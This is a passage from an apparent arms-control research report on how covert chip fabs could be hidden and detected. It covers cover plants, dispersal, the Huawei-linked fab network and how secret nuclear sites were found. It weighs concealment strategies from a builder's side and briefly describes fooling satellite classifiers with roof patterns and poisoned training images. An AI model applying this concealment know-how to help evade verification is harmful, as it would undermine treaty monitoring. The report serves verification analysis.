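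These findings are about sites that analysts already had reason to watch, and analysts partly inferred what the sites are for. The New York Times labels the main building at Pingtong a "probable" plutonium facility. *Satellite images reveal surge in building activity at Iranian nuclear site* (Gooch, 2026) describes how researchers used six years of radar images to follow digging at Iran's Pickaxe Mountain, a suspected nuclear site with two deep tunnel complexes. The researchers knew the location from the start. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a Chinese underground submarine base existed for nearly three decades before the public could see it in commercial images, although there had long been rumours of it.

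### Inside another factory

Plant C, the small fab inside an existing industrial complex, avoids most of this work. Its operators don't need to hide its traces because the host complex's real business explains them, so better images and more accurate meters only confirm that business.

A facility that hides a fab has to do the work it claims to do. Feng reports that Chinese state media described new fields of missile silos as wind farms until 2024, but satellite images had already revealed the silos in 2021. Analysts could see silo hatches and roads for loading missiles, which a wind farm doesn't need. A display factory that actually made displays would be much harder to dismiss as a cover.

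Analysts can still check whether a plant's capacity fits its stated purpose. In *China's Uranium Enrichment Expansion*, Zhang (2026) does this for plants that can make both reactor fuel and bomb material. He uses satellite images and Chinese sources to estimate that China's enrichment capacity will have roughly doubled between 2020 and the end of 2026, and compares that capacity with the needs of Chinese power stations and the timing of the nuclear build-up. He concludes that the expansion is probably partly for weapons and that the Emeishan plant is the most likely source. This conclusion is an inference, because the images don't show what the plants' output is for.

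The same method would work less well on a fab. Plant B adds so little to a large host's power and chemical use that ordinary estimation errors could hide it. Its wafers are also easy to miss. A 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 grams, so 32,000 of them weigh about 4 tonnes. Over a year, that is about 25 boxes of 25 wafers a week, which would fit in a van.

What an analyst should look for depends on the host:

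| Host | What the host explains | What it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Display factory | Cleanroom, steady power, pure water, etching and cleaning gases | 300 mm wafers, immersion DUV scanners, wafer-polishing tools and people who can use them |
| 28 nm fab | All of the above | More exposures per wafer, 7 nm-class chips, a wing closed to most staff |
| Steelworks or aluminium smelter | Heavy power use, heat, stacks and, at a steelworks, gas columns | Cleanroom, ultrapure water, NF3 and any chipmaking tool |

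A steelworks or smelter is the weakest of these covers. It would hide plant B's electrical load well, since 13 MW is about 3% of what a large smelter draws, but the dust and vibration would make it a poor place to produce chips. A 28 nm fab is the strongest cover, because it already uses immersion scanners and employs people who know how to run them. Its owner could order a few more scanners without attracting much attention. A willing owner might not be hard to find, since SemiAnalysis describes Huawei's state-backed network of fabs as actively evading US export controls.

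If the agreement requires states to declare every fab, a 28 nm plant is a riskier place to hide a secret fab than a display factory, because inspectors can visit the plant and may ask to see the wing next door. The display factory would not be on their list. If states must declare only advanced fabs, the 28 nm plant doesn't have this disadvantage, which is another reason to require states to declare every fab.

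Hiding a fab inside a host plant also gives inspectors fewer places to search. The earlier satellite search example assumed a country with 100 display factories and similar plants. Inspectors with the right to visit 20 a year could see all of them in five years, but they could not search the whole country on foot. The host's staff, auditors and equipment suppliers might also become curious about a closed wing.

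### Spread over several buildings

AI computing is fairly easy to disperse. Scher and Thiergart describe splitting a training run that needs 100,000 H100s across 20 data centres with 5,000 each. They argue that a state that wanted to break an agreement could afford this even if it cost 30% more. Google has already trained its Gemini models across several data centres. The chips in each centre do similar work and exchange only data, so a twentieth of a data centre is still usable. A fab can't be split this way, because a twentieth of its tools couldn't make a chip.

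Putting a fab's steps in different buildings would create regular lorry traffic and slow production. A 7 nm-class wafer goes through lithography more than 80 times, so if the scanners were in a separate building, each wafer would make at least 160 journeys between the two buildings. Plant B starts 1,280 boxes of wafers a year, which would mean about 205,000 box journeys a year, or 560 a day. With 20 boxes in each lorry, an observer would see 28 loads a day on the same route. If each journey took two hours, including waiting and handling, production of every wafer would take 13 days longer.

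The journeys would also damage some wafers. Traces of ammonia in the air can spoil some photoresists, and freshly etched surfaces can corrode if they wait too long for the next step. Sealed boxes filled with nitrogen help, but shocks on the road can still shake particles loose. If each journey ruined one good chip in 1,000, 85% would survive 160 journeys (0.999¹⁶⁰), and a yield of 50% would fall to 43%. If each journey ruined one in 200, the yield would fall to 22%, and the plant would need more than twice as many wafers for the same output.

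A more sensible place to split the process is after the transistors are finished, so that each wafer could cross between the two buildings just once. Fabs already keep the copper used for wiring away from unfinished transistors, because it can ruin them. But both halves need lithography, etching, deposition and cleaning, so the builder would have to buy many kinds of tool twice.

The alternative is several small fabs that each run the whole process. About 50 of plant B's 300 tools come from rounding up to whole machines, and the builder would have to round up again at every site:

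total tools ≈ 250 + 52 × number of sites

Four sites would need about 460 tools, at an extra cost of roughly $1 billion. The formula no longer holds for ten sites, because each site must have at least one tool from each of the 105 groups. Ten sites would therefore need at least 1,050 tools, more than three times as many as one site, and a single breakdown could stop production at any site. Each site would also need its own experienced engineers, who would have fewer wafers to learn from, so yields would probably improve more slowly.

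In return, each site would be harder to notice. With four sites, each would have about 2,300 m² of cleanroom and draw about 5 MW, which is common for a factory. But the analyst would have four chances to find one. Suppose plant B has a 30% chance of being noticed. If each small site has a 10% chance and the chances are independent, the probability of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Dispersal makes discovery less likely here only if it reduces the chance for each site below about 8.5%. It would still limit the damage from discovery, since the other three sites might continue to run.

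### Fooling image-analysis software

Analysts can't look closely at every building in a country, so they increasingly let software choose which images they see. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) cites research on threats to this kind of analysis, including attempts to hide objects from detectors with specially designed patterns, and "backdoor" attacks, in which someone tampers with training images so that the software later makes a mistake the attacker chose.

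A fab's roof has plenty of room for a pattern meant to fool detection software, but hiding a building this way would be harder than fooling a detector once in a laboratory. The pattern would have to work in different seasons and sunlight, against software that the builder may never have seen. Most of the attacks cited by He date from 2018 to 2023, and they may not work on newer software. A person looking at the image might also wonder why a factory had such a strange roof. There seems to be no published test of such a pattern on a fab.

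Backdoors planted in a classifier's training data may be the greater danger. Only about 600 known fabs are available for training, so a few dozen false or altered images would be a noticeable share of the data. An intelligence service can reduce this risk by ordering its own images of fabs it knows to be real.

A simple second search could also find a fab that the classifier missed. Suppose a pattern cut the classifier's chance of flagging the fab from 95% to 20%. Software that compares old and new images could still list every large industrial building put up in the past ten years, because it only has to detect change. This list would be much longer than the classifier's, but it would include the fab. Jamming radar satellites is no better for the builder, because the interference can leave bright stripes across the image that reveal roughly where the transmitter is.

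### Which traces each strategy weakens

The table compares each strategy with an ordinary fab on open ground. For the strategy of using several buildings, "weakened" describes each site's traces, not the chance of finding at least one site.

| Channel | Underground | Inside another factory | Several buildings | Fooling software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images of construction | Strengthened by waste rock and a longer job | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened |
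| Images of the finished plant | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened |
| Heat | Weakened if a river carries it away | Weakened | Weakened | Unchanged |
| Power and water records | Unchanged | Weakened | Weakened | Unchanged |
| Air samples | Unchanged | Weakened, except in heavy industry | Weakened | Unchanged |
| Tool sales and service | Unchanged | Weakened in a chip fab, otherwise unchanged | Strengthened | Unchanged |
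| Land records and contractors | Strengthened by tunnelling and evictions | Weakened | Strengthened | Unchanged |
| Human sources | Strengthened by more builders | Unchanged, with fewer builders but more onlookers | Strengthened | Unchanged |

No strategy weakens every trace, but hiding a fab inside an older chip fab weakens all of them except human evidence. Even that exception is debatable. If the host's employees took the new wing for an ordinary production line, fewer people might know the secret than at a plant built from scratch.

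Combining ways of hiding a fab doesn't necessarily keep it secret. The 816 plant was built inside a mountain and also had a cover name. A fab built under an existing factory could also combine methods by using the factory's power connection and gas supply, but the builder would have to remove the rock in view of the factory's staff and hire tunnellers who would not otherwise know about the site. The builder would also still have to buy the same tools as for any other fab.

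Analysts can also combine methods. Wasil and colleagues compare verification methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in the others. This works only if the methods have different weaknesses. If a secret fab is hidden inside a declared one, images, heat, power records and air samples all fail because the host's own chipmaking explains what they detect. A service engineer who counts more scanners than the owner declared would help much more than another satellite.

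## How Huawei-linked fabs came to light

The best-documented fabs with a disguised owner are a group of Chinese plants that outsiders have linked to Huawei, the telecoms and chip-design company. In 2019 the US government put Huawei on its Entity List, which means suppliers need a licence to send it American technology. A fab that Huawei openly owned would therefore have trouble buying tools, while one registered to an unlisted company could buy most of them freely. Nobody seriously disputes that the main plants exist or that chip companies run them, but there is disagreement about who controls those companies and what they make.

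### Owners and executives

The US government acted first against PXW, a Shenzhen company founded in 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* restricted it in December 2022 because it might divert goods to a company already on the list. The rule did not identify that company, although it named Huawei when it restricted the memory maker YMTC for a similar reason. A Reuters story in Lincoln Daily News, *Biden blacklists China's YMTC, crackdowns on AI chip sector*, described PXW as a start-up fab backed by the Shenzhen government and led by a former Huawei executive. Outsiders were less sure what PXW did, and DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, called it a company that procured chipmaking equipment and materials.

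SwaySure, a memory-chip company founded in March 2022, attracted publicity almost from the start. By June, EqualOcean had described the company without mentioning Huawei, reporting its capital (5 billion yuan, or $745 million), its sole owner (the city of Shenzhen) and its best-known recruit, Yukio Sakamoto, a former president of the Japanese memory maker Elpida.

The wider pattern became public in August 2023, when Bloomberg reported on a presentation that the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade group, had given to its members. According to Business Recorder's *Huawei is building secret network for chips, trade group warns* (2023), the association said that Huawei had acquired at least two existing plants, was building three others and was receiving an estimated $30 billion from the state. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions*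 identifies the existing plants as those of JHICC and SiEn, a company in Qingdao. It adds that Huawei was helping PXW and Pensun, both in Shenzhen, build plants, and that SwaySure would be a supplier.

The association did not publish its evidence. Its members include Huawei's competitors, which is a reason for caution. But Verdict reports that the association had also lobbied against further US restrictions on China's technology sector, and a warning about secret fabs was likely to lead to more restrictions.

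Anyone can repeat part of this work with a Chinese company register, which names each company's shareholders. The analyst looks up those shareholders, then their shareholders, until reaching a person or a government. *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition*, by Tsai and Li, traces PXW, Pensun, SwaySure and a fourth company, Pengjin, to Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, a city investment company. This ownership trail does not reach Huawei. It shows that the four companies share a backer, but Chinese cities invest in many chip companies, and Shenzhen has funded 12 firms in the supply chain.

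The connection to Huawei has to come from other evidence, such as an executive's career. For SiCarrier, a toolmaker with the same city owner, it came from an alias. Sinocities' *China's chip cities* points out that the US Commerce Department lists "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" as another name for SiCarrier. If that is right, SiCarrier was once part of Huawei, a much stronger link than a shared shareholder. The Commerce Department did not explain how it learned the name.

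Pensun also appears in English as PST, PengXinXu, Pengxinshu and PXX, partly because it changed its name. A search for only one of these names will miss records filed under the others, so it is safer to search for both the old and new registered Chinese names.

### Neighbouring buildings and a bridge

In the October 2024 report that estimated the network's spending on foreign tools at $7.3 billion, SemiAnalysis also combined satellite images with a chart of how these companies were related. Pengjin, a start-up that works with gallium nitride, a material used in power electronics, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW. Pensun's new fab stood next to one of SMIC's. PXW and SMIC were on the Entity List, but Pengjin and Pensun were not. Pengjin could therefore import the tools that PXW could not, except for a few, such as EUV machines, that no Chinese company may buy.

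The method is to find each company's address, locate it in a satellite image, identify the owners of the surrounding buildings and check those owners against the list of restricted companies. SemiAnalysis says this took "some satellite photos in trivial time", but it already had the company names, which other people had spent two years collecting.

Proximity to a restricted company is weak evidence by itself. Cities often put chip companies in the same industrial park because the companies need the same power, water and gases, so many fabs will be neighbours for innocent reasons. The images of Pengjin and PXW show that moving a tool from one to the other would be easy, but not that anyone did it.

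The bridge linking two SMIC fabs is better evidence because it exists to carry wafers between them. According to SemiAnalysis, one building was on the Entity List and worked on advanced logic for AI chips. The other was officially for older processes, so it could import tools that are useful for advanced ones too. A wafer could leave the restricted building, go through a step on an imported tool next door and come back. The tool would stay in the building named on its export paperwork, so an official who checked would find it there.

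SemiAnalysis had no direct evidence that advanced wafers made this trip. It reasonably asked readers whether they believed that SMIC shared nothing over the bridge, but settling the matter would take the track's transport records or an account from someone who works there.

The rules made this possible by treating a single production line as two places. Some US licence requirements depend on whether advanced chips are produced at a particular "facility", and SMIC's two buildings counted as separate facilities. SemiAnalysis would solve this by treating all fabs in China as interchangeable. An agreement on AI chips could use a narrower rule that counts all buildings exchanging unfinished wafers as one fab. Inspectors with the right to visit one building could then follow the track into the next.

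Five weeks after SemiAnalysis's report, the US government restricted several of the companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) names ten companies as posing a significant risk of contributing to Huawei's efforts to make advanced chips, including Pensun, SwaySure, SiEn and SiCarrier but not Pengjin. The rule also restricted a SMIC research company in Shanghai that had bought or tried to buy American tools that might support advanced production at restricted companies' plants.

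### Satellite images of Guanlan

In May 2025 the Financial Times located three of the sites, all in Guanlan on the outskirts of Shenzhen, and linked them to Huawei. Its reporters relied on people familiar with the matter, visits near the sites and satellite images from Planet Labs, according to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*.

A post by huemens in the online forum discussion *Chinese semiconductor thread II* quotes the article and gives the dates of its images. SiCarrier and SwaySure ran two of the sites, both completed in 2024. Huawei ran the third, which would make its Ascend AI chips and 7 nm processors for its phones. Construction there was due to finish within months, but production would take at least another year because Huawei wanted to use mostly Chinese tools that were still in testing.

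The Financial Times published an image of SwaySure's site from April 2022, before construction, and one of the plant from April 2025. For the Huawei site it used images from April 2021, 2022 and 2025. The images are too far apart to date the work closely, but OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China* gives 2022 as the newspaper's date for the start of work. Free Sentinel-2 images could probably narrow that date to a few weeks.

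The three plants share what the newspaper called a "distinctive style", which suggests a common architect or client but doesn't show who runs each building. The Elec, a South Korean publication, soon disagreed about one of them. Tsai and Li report that its sources thought the supposed Huawei plant probably belonged to SwaySure. The Elec's study of satellite images suggested that SwaySure had three fabs, one of them equipped only with SiCarrier's tools. Both publications had images but relied on people to identify the plants' operators.

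Some later accounts also overstated the finding. heise online reported that Huawei had put the plant into operation, although the plant was expected to need at least another year of work, according to the article quoted on the forum. More than a year later, in July 2026, TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* still described Huawei as relying on SMIC for its processors.

### The count of 11 fabs

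The figure of 11 Huawei fabs, often repeated in reports from 2026, dates from May 2025 and comes from The Elec and another Korean outlet, which cited industry sources. As Tsai and Li relay it, Huawei controls seven companies with 11 fabs, and up to 20 sites if research centres count. The seven are the four Shenzhen companies, SiEn, JHICC and DGGMT, a company in Dongguan. One insider said that the whole industry regarded them as Huawei's and that even factory employees talked about it. This is evidence that the belief was widespread, but the employees may have been repeating what they had read.

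The fab count is unreliable. Tsai and Li's article lists five production fabs for SiEn and two each for PXW and Pensun, nine in total. Adding the three that The Elec attributes to SwaySure makes 12, but that excludes JHICC, which also has active production lines. Tsai and Li also report that at least five of the fabs can make chips below 7 nm, but they don't explain the basis for this.

In July 2026, DIGITIMES's *華為傳進軍DRAM製造 深圳蓋12吋晶圓廠挑戰記憶體三雄* reported that Huawei and SwaySure had started a project to build a memory fab in Shenzhen. It would start with a 28 nm process and aim for 140,000 wafers a month, seven times the output of plant A, the commercial-scale reference fab. A plant that size would be impossible to overlook, but the evidence for it is thin. Slashdot's *Is Huawei Building Its Own DRAM Fab?* carries an article that traces the details to analysts' posts on X and calls the story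 a rumour. In August, *China's Memory Manufacturing Push* found no independent confirmation. SwaySure already had a plant in Guanlan, so the project could be an expansion of that one.

TechRadar combined the memory plant and the 11 fabs into one account of "mounting evidence". It traced the first link between Huawei and SwaySure to the 2025 Financial Times article, although the Semiconductor Industry Association had linked the two companies in 2023 and the US government had done so in 2024. Much of the coverage repeats a few original claims, so the number of articles is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

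### How long identification took

The table gives the earliest dated public link to Huawei for each plant. It leaves out SiCarrier's complex because SiCarrier mainly makes tools. It shows the delay as a range where only the year of a plant's start is known.

| Site | Start of construction | First public link to Huawei | Delay | Evidence that came first | What stayed unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
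| PXW, Shenzhen | Unknown; company founded in 2021 | December 2022 | 12–24 months from founding | An executive's career and city backing | Process and output |
| SwaySure, Guanlan | 2022, after April | August 2023 | 8–17 months | Industry presentation | Who controls it; number of fabs |
| Pensun, Shenzhen | By August 2023 | August 2023 | Unknown | Industry presentation | Process; any sharing with SMIC |
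| SiEn and JHICC | Existing plants | August 2023 | Does not apply | Industry presentation | How and when Huawei took control, if it did |
| Pengjin, Shenzhen | By October 2024 | October 2024 | Unknown | Company records and images | Any sharing of tools with PXW |
| Site attributed to Huawei, Guanlan | 2022 | May 2025 | 28–40 months | People familiar with the site, then images | Operator; whether it makes 7 nm chips |
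| SwaySure memory project | Unknown | July 2026 | Unknown | Industry rumours | Whether it is real, and where |

Some of these delays may be overestimated. eeNews Europe's *Huawei reportedly building secret fab network* cites an earlier report that Huawei and Shenzhen were supporting a new chipmaker, and SemiAnalysis credits Nikkei Asia with reporting on the network too. Governments may have known about the plants before any newspaper did.

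Reporters identified SwaySure sooner than they located its plant. Bloomberg's report linked the company to Huawei within 17 months of the start of construction, while the Financial Times's images of the plant came 28 to 37 months after construction started.

How much the delay matters depends on when a fab starts production. The Guanlan site attributed to Huawei became public at least a year before it was due to operate, which would have left time to act. But Huawei was building with untested tools, which may have slowed the project. Chinese fabs take an average of about 22 months from the start of construction to production, according to VerWey. At that pace, a plant exposed 28 to 40 months after construction began would already have run for 6 to 18 months. In that time, plant B, the small 7 nm-class reference fab, could make the equivalent of 160,000 to 470,000 H100s at full output and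 a 50% yield.

### Huawei's denials

Huawei did not respond to the 2023 report, according to TechNode's *SIA raises concerns over Huawei's expanding chip facility networks in China* (2023). In the Reuters summary that Business Recorder published, Huawei denied being a security risk, which does not address who owns the fabs. In 2025 the company denied links with SiCarrier and SwaySure, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei costruisce fabbriche segrete di chip per combattere le sanzioni statunitensi*. It has since also rejected reports that it runs a network of state-backed fabs.

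The denials are weak evidence, because Huawei would have good reason to issue them whether or not they were true. They are consistent with the company registers, which list the city of Shenzhen as the owner of the Shenzhen companies. SiEn belongs to a state body in Qingdao, so if Huawei "acquired" its plant, as the Semiconductor Industry Association said, Huawei must have gained control in a way that the ownership records don't show.

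TechRadar considers the US restrictions the strongest evidence that these companies form one network. The restrictions are important, and the December 2022 action against PXW can't have been a reaction to the association's warning, which came eight months later. But to restrict a company, the government needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that it is involved in harmful activity or poses a significant risk of it, and the committee that decides can add a company by majority vote. In 2024 the committee found that the ten companies might contribute to Huawei's efforts, but it did not have to show that Huawei owned or ran any of them. The committee may have relied on intercepted messages or only on published newspaper articles.

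Huawei nevertheless very likely has close ties to several of these companies. A former executive, an alias, insiders' accounts and two US government decisions all suggest this, and so many different kinds of evidence are unlikely to all be wrong. It is less certain that Huawei directs the daily work of all seven companies. The evidence is weakest on what the plants make, which would matter most under an agreement on AI chips. Public reporting does not establish that the disputed Guanlan plant has produced any 7 nm chips.

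### Plants that could not appear in the table

These plants were all visible. *Huawei To Dodge US Sanctions With 'Secret' Network Of Chip Factories* reproduces the caption of a photograph in Bloomberg's 2023 report that showed Pensun's plant under construction. Reporters could visit the area around the Guanlan sites. The companies also needed licences, investors and experienced staff, so they had registered names and, in SwaySure's case, a famous recruit. The owners kept secret who was behind the companies and which processes they planned to run.

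The case is therefore good evidence that outsiders can identify a fab's concealed owner, at least where company registers are open, but much weaker evidence that they can find a fab built to escape notice. The published accounts, like Reuters' report on the secret EUV laboratory in the same city, start from a company name or an informant. None describes an analyst finding an unexplained fab by searching satellite images of the whole country.

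The table also can't include plants that nobody has found. If China had started 20 disguised fabs in 2022, and outsiders had found ten within three years and never found the rest, the table would look the same as if there had been only ten. The table can't yet include delays of five years or more for plants started since the beginning of 2022, because less than five years have passed since then.

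Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they have missed, which compares two separate counts. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers in each count and m is the number that appear in both, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m

The Semiconductor Industry Association's presentation named five companies with fabs, and The Elec's list had seven, including all five. The formula gives 5 × 7 ÷ 5 = 7, which would leave no companies to find, but it assumes that the two counts are independent and that every company is equally easy to find. The Elec's reporters had probably read about the association's list, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. A well-hidden company would also be likely to escape both lists. Seven is therefore closer to a minimum than an estimate of the true number, and even that depends on all seven really being Huawei's.

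## How secret nuclear sites were found, and how a fab compares

Secret nuclear sites are better evidence than the Huawei-linked fabs of how outsiders find a plant that a state is trying hard to hide. Iran, Syria, North Korea and Iraq all built such sites, and officials and scientists have since described how several were found.

Most of these sites were for enriching uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors usually need 3 to 5%, and bombs need about 90%. A centrifuge plant spins uranium as a gas, uranium hexafluoride, very fast in tall, thin cylinders. The slightly heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall, leaving gas with more uranium-235 closer to the middle. One centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly, so engineers connect a hundred or more in a cascade, where each stage feeds the next. The same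 machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

### Natanz and Fordow

Natanz, in central Iran, became public on 14 August 2002, when an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, held a press conference in Washington. The group described two secret sites that Iran was building behind front companies (Gerami and Goldschmidt, 2012). Many people still credit the group with the discovery.

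The nonproliferation researcher Jeffrey Lewis disagrees in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006). He quotes a December 2002 article by the journalist Mark Hibbs, whose sources said that American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year, based on satellite images and procurement information. About six months before the article, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had received the site's exact coordinates. Lewis thinks someone then leaked the information to the opposition group, which got the plant's purpose wrong.

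Construction began in 2000 according to the Carnegie Endowment (2003), or in 2001 according to Iran Watch, so American suspicions formed within two years. Iran had made the site easier to notice by digging two enormous pits for the underground halls. By December 2002 it was already covering some of the structures with earth, so an analyst who began looking later would have seen much less.

It is less clear what made analysts look at Natanz. Lewis also cites a claim by the author Ron Suskind that in the 1990s the United States recruited a member of the Khan network, a smuggling ring that sold Pakistani centrifuge technology. If so, analysts may have known that Iran was buying centrifuge technology before they knew where it would go. IAEA inspectors first visited Natanz in February 2003, four years before the main plant began operating.

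Fordow, Iran's second enrichment plant, is inside a mountain near Qom. The American, British and French leaders revealed it on 25 September 2009, four days after Iran sent the IAEA a vague letter about a new plant. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), officials said they had known about it for several years. They had been looking for such a site because inspectors were already at Natanz, which made Natanz a poor place to produce bomb material.

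Satellite images could not settle when Fordow became a nuclear site. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) reports construction there from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran May Have Been Re-Purposed* says the early tunnels were probably one of many military tunnel sites. Brannan's *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* puts the start of work on the enrichment plant between January 2006 and June 2007. Iran said it began in the second half of 2007.

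White House officials said disclosing the Qom site early would have been a mistake, because a site at that stage "could have multiple uses". They waited until the construction fitted only a centrifuge plant. According to the U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, analysts reached high confidence only in 2009. But the officials also said they had information about the plant's intended use from the beginning. Images can't show what a builder intends, so this information probably came from a person, an intercepted message or a stolen document.

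Some reporters doubted this account. IPS's *NIE Reveals Qom Facility Followed 2007 Bush Threats* (2009) cites a source who said that a 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iran mentioned no evidence of a second enrichment site, even though American intelligence was already watching the tunnels. The early evidence may have been weaker than the officials later implied, or too secret to include.

The U.S. government's *Public Points for Qom Disclosure* describes a site on a Revolutionary Guard base that only the most senior officials of Iran's atomic energy organisation knew about. When IAEA inspectors visited in October 2009, they found space for about 3,000 centrifuges, but Iran had not yet installed any.

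### Al Kibar

Syria's reactor at Al Kibar took longer to identify. The U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), given seven months after Israel bombed the site, explains the case. The first clue was contacts between North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrian officials, which analysts later traced back to about 1997. By 2003 analysts judged that the contacts probably concerned nuclear work, but they didn't know where the work was, even though Syria had probably started building the reactor in 2001.

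In 2005 new information pointed to the Dayr az Zawr region in eastern Syria. Analysts searched images of the region and found a large, unexplained building near the Euphrates. Its exterior was already complete, and it looked much the same in the only sharp image in the archive. Syria had hidden the reactor in a canyon, added thin outer walls and a false roof to change its outline, and piled up earth to block the view from below. Pipes carried river water to an underground tank, so the building needed no visible cooling towers.

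Photographs taken on the ground settled the question. In spring 2007 the United States obtained dozens, some showing the reactor vessel during construction. Analysts matched the windows, doors and ducts in the photographs to those in satellite images to confirm that both showed the same building. By early August the reactor could have started without further visible work. Israel destroyed it on 6 September.

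Even then, the officials had only low confidence that Syria wanted the plutonium for weapons. They saw no other use for it, but they had not found a plant to extract it or any work on a bomb. Similarly, an analyst might prove that a building is a fab without being able to prove what its owner plans to do with the chips.

### North Korea

North Korea kept an enrichment plant out of public view for about 16 years. The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018) describes a large hall inside a walled compound, one kilometre from a main road out of Pyongyang. A 2001 image shows fields on the site, and one from April 2002 shows the hall under construction. An American intelligence source said the United States noticed the construction in 2007 but did not suspect the site had a nuclear role until 2010.

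Outside researchers found the site in 2018 from its name. The Washington Post had reported that US intelligence called a secret enrichment plant Kangson, an old name for the town of Chollima. Lewis and his colleagues examined the large facilities around the town and compared them with North Korean footage of leaders' visits to factories. Only one large facility never appeared in the footage. In eight winter images, its roof had no snow while nearby roofs were covered, so something was heating the building.

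Lewis still said he could not tell whether it was an enrichment plant. 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) argued that the site lacked the infrastructure for enrichment and looked more like a factory for centrifuge parts. The dispute largely ended when North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un inspecting centrifuges, which analysts matched to Kangson, according to NK Pro's *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024). Until then, specialists had known the exact building for six years and had many images of it, but could not agree on what was inside.

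North Korea revealed another plant by choice in November 2010, when it showed the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall with 2,000 centrifuges at its Yongbyon nuclear complex. Hecker (2010), in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, reports that his hosts said they had started work in April 2009 and finished a few days before his visit. The plant was in a former fuel-rod factory that he had visited in 2008. Analysts were watching the complex closely enough to spot the pit for a new reactor there, but they had missed the centrifuges. The centrifuge plant is the closest nuclear equivalent of plant C, the small fab inside an existing industrial complex.

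The most recent discovery was much faster. North Korea began another building at Yongbyon in mid-December 2024 and had largely finished the outside by early June 2025, according to the Washington research centre CSIS. On 9 June the head of the IAEA said publicly that its size and features resembled those of Kangson. Lewis and Lair were already monitoring the site, as they report in *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon*. Confirmation again came from inside the building, when Kim visited in June 2026. The IAEA compared the official photographs with satellite images and concluded that the plant could hold up to 28 cascades, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026).

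### What Iraq got away with

Iraq is the clearest failure of detection. Baker notes that it nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, which then focused on the sites it had declared. One of its secret projects enriched uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. The outside world learned of the project only after the 1991 Gulf War.

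Iraq hid its electromagnetic enrichment program even though the method uses far more electricity than centrifuges, so power use can't be relied on to reveal a secret plant. Analysts also had little reason to look for a method that other countries had given up. Inspectors searching for secret fabs could similarly miss one that makes advanced chips by slower methods if they looked only for EUV machines.

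States responded by giving the IAEA stronger powers to investigate undeclared sites. Baker finds no known major failure under the strongest version of the system, though this excludes any undiscovered violations. The IAEA still depends on national intelligence agencies for many of its leads.

### How long discovery took

The table measures each delay from the start of construction. Ranges reflect uncertain start dates.

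| Site | Until intelligence services suspected its purpose | Until the public knew | First known clue | What satellite images added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Up to 2 years | 8–31 months | Images and procurement, perhaps after a human source | Showed the pits and the location |
| Fordow | Unclear; 1½–3½ years to high confidence | 27–44 months | Undisclosed information about its intended use | Followed construction, but could not show its purpose at first |
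| Al Kibar | 5–6 years to identify the reactor | 6–7 years | Contacts between North Koreans and Syrians | Found the building once analysts knew the region |
| Kangson | 8–10 years | 16–17 years | Images of construction | Located the site for the public, but left its purpose in dispute |
| Yongbyon, first hall | No sign that they knew | 19 months | North Korea showed it to a visitor | Missed it |
| Yongbyon, second plant | Less than 6 months | 6 months | Images of construction | Suggested its purpose from its likeness to Kangson |

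Images often provided the first view of a building, but they quickly revealed its likely purpose only at the second Yongbyon plant, where analysts were already watching the site and had a similar building to compare it with. Elsewhere, analysts needed information about people, purchases or plans. Even when images located a site, other information had usually narrowed the search. Benito's *How Analysts Uncover Covert Nuclear Facilities with Planet Data* describes another such search. In 2020, Iran announced a new underground plant, and Lewis's team then used daily images to find construction near Natanz.

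Human sources and intercepted messages were probably more important than the table suggests. Governments can discuss a satellite image without putting anyone in danger, but they rarely explain how they obtained a photograph from inside a reactor. At the 2008 briefing on Syria, officials refused to say where the photographs came from.

Some of the older delays would probably be shorter today. Google Earth had no images of Kangson between 2001 and 2009, and American analysts had no sharp image of Al Kibar before Syria disguised it. In *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access*, Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) report that commercial satellites can now photograph the whole planet every day, so image archives should have far fewer gaps.

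The delays are harmful only if the plant is already working. Intelligence services identified Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar before they could operate, and the IAEA drew attention to the second Yongbyon plant while it was still under construction. Kangson is the worrying case because it may have been running as early as 2003, which Lewis estimated from its snow-free roof. That was seven years before the United States suspected it had a nuclear role.

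### Why a centrifuge plant leaves so few traces

A centrifuge plant can be very small. Hecker estimated that each centrifuge at Yongbyon was about 20 cm wide and 1.8 metres tall. The 2,000 machines stood in two halls, each 50 metres long and 12 to 15 metres wide, for a total of 1,200 to 1,500 m², which is less than the area of a large supermarket.

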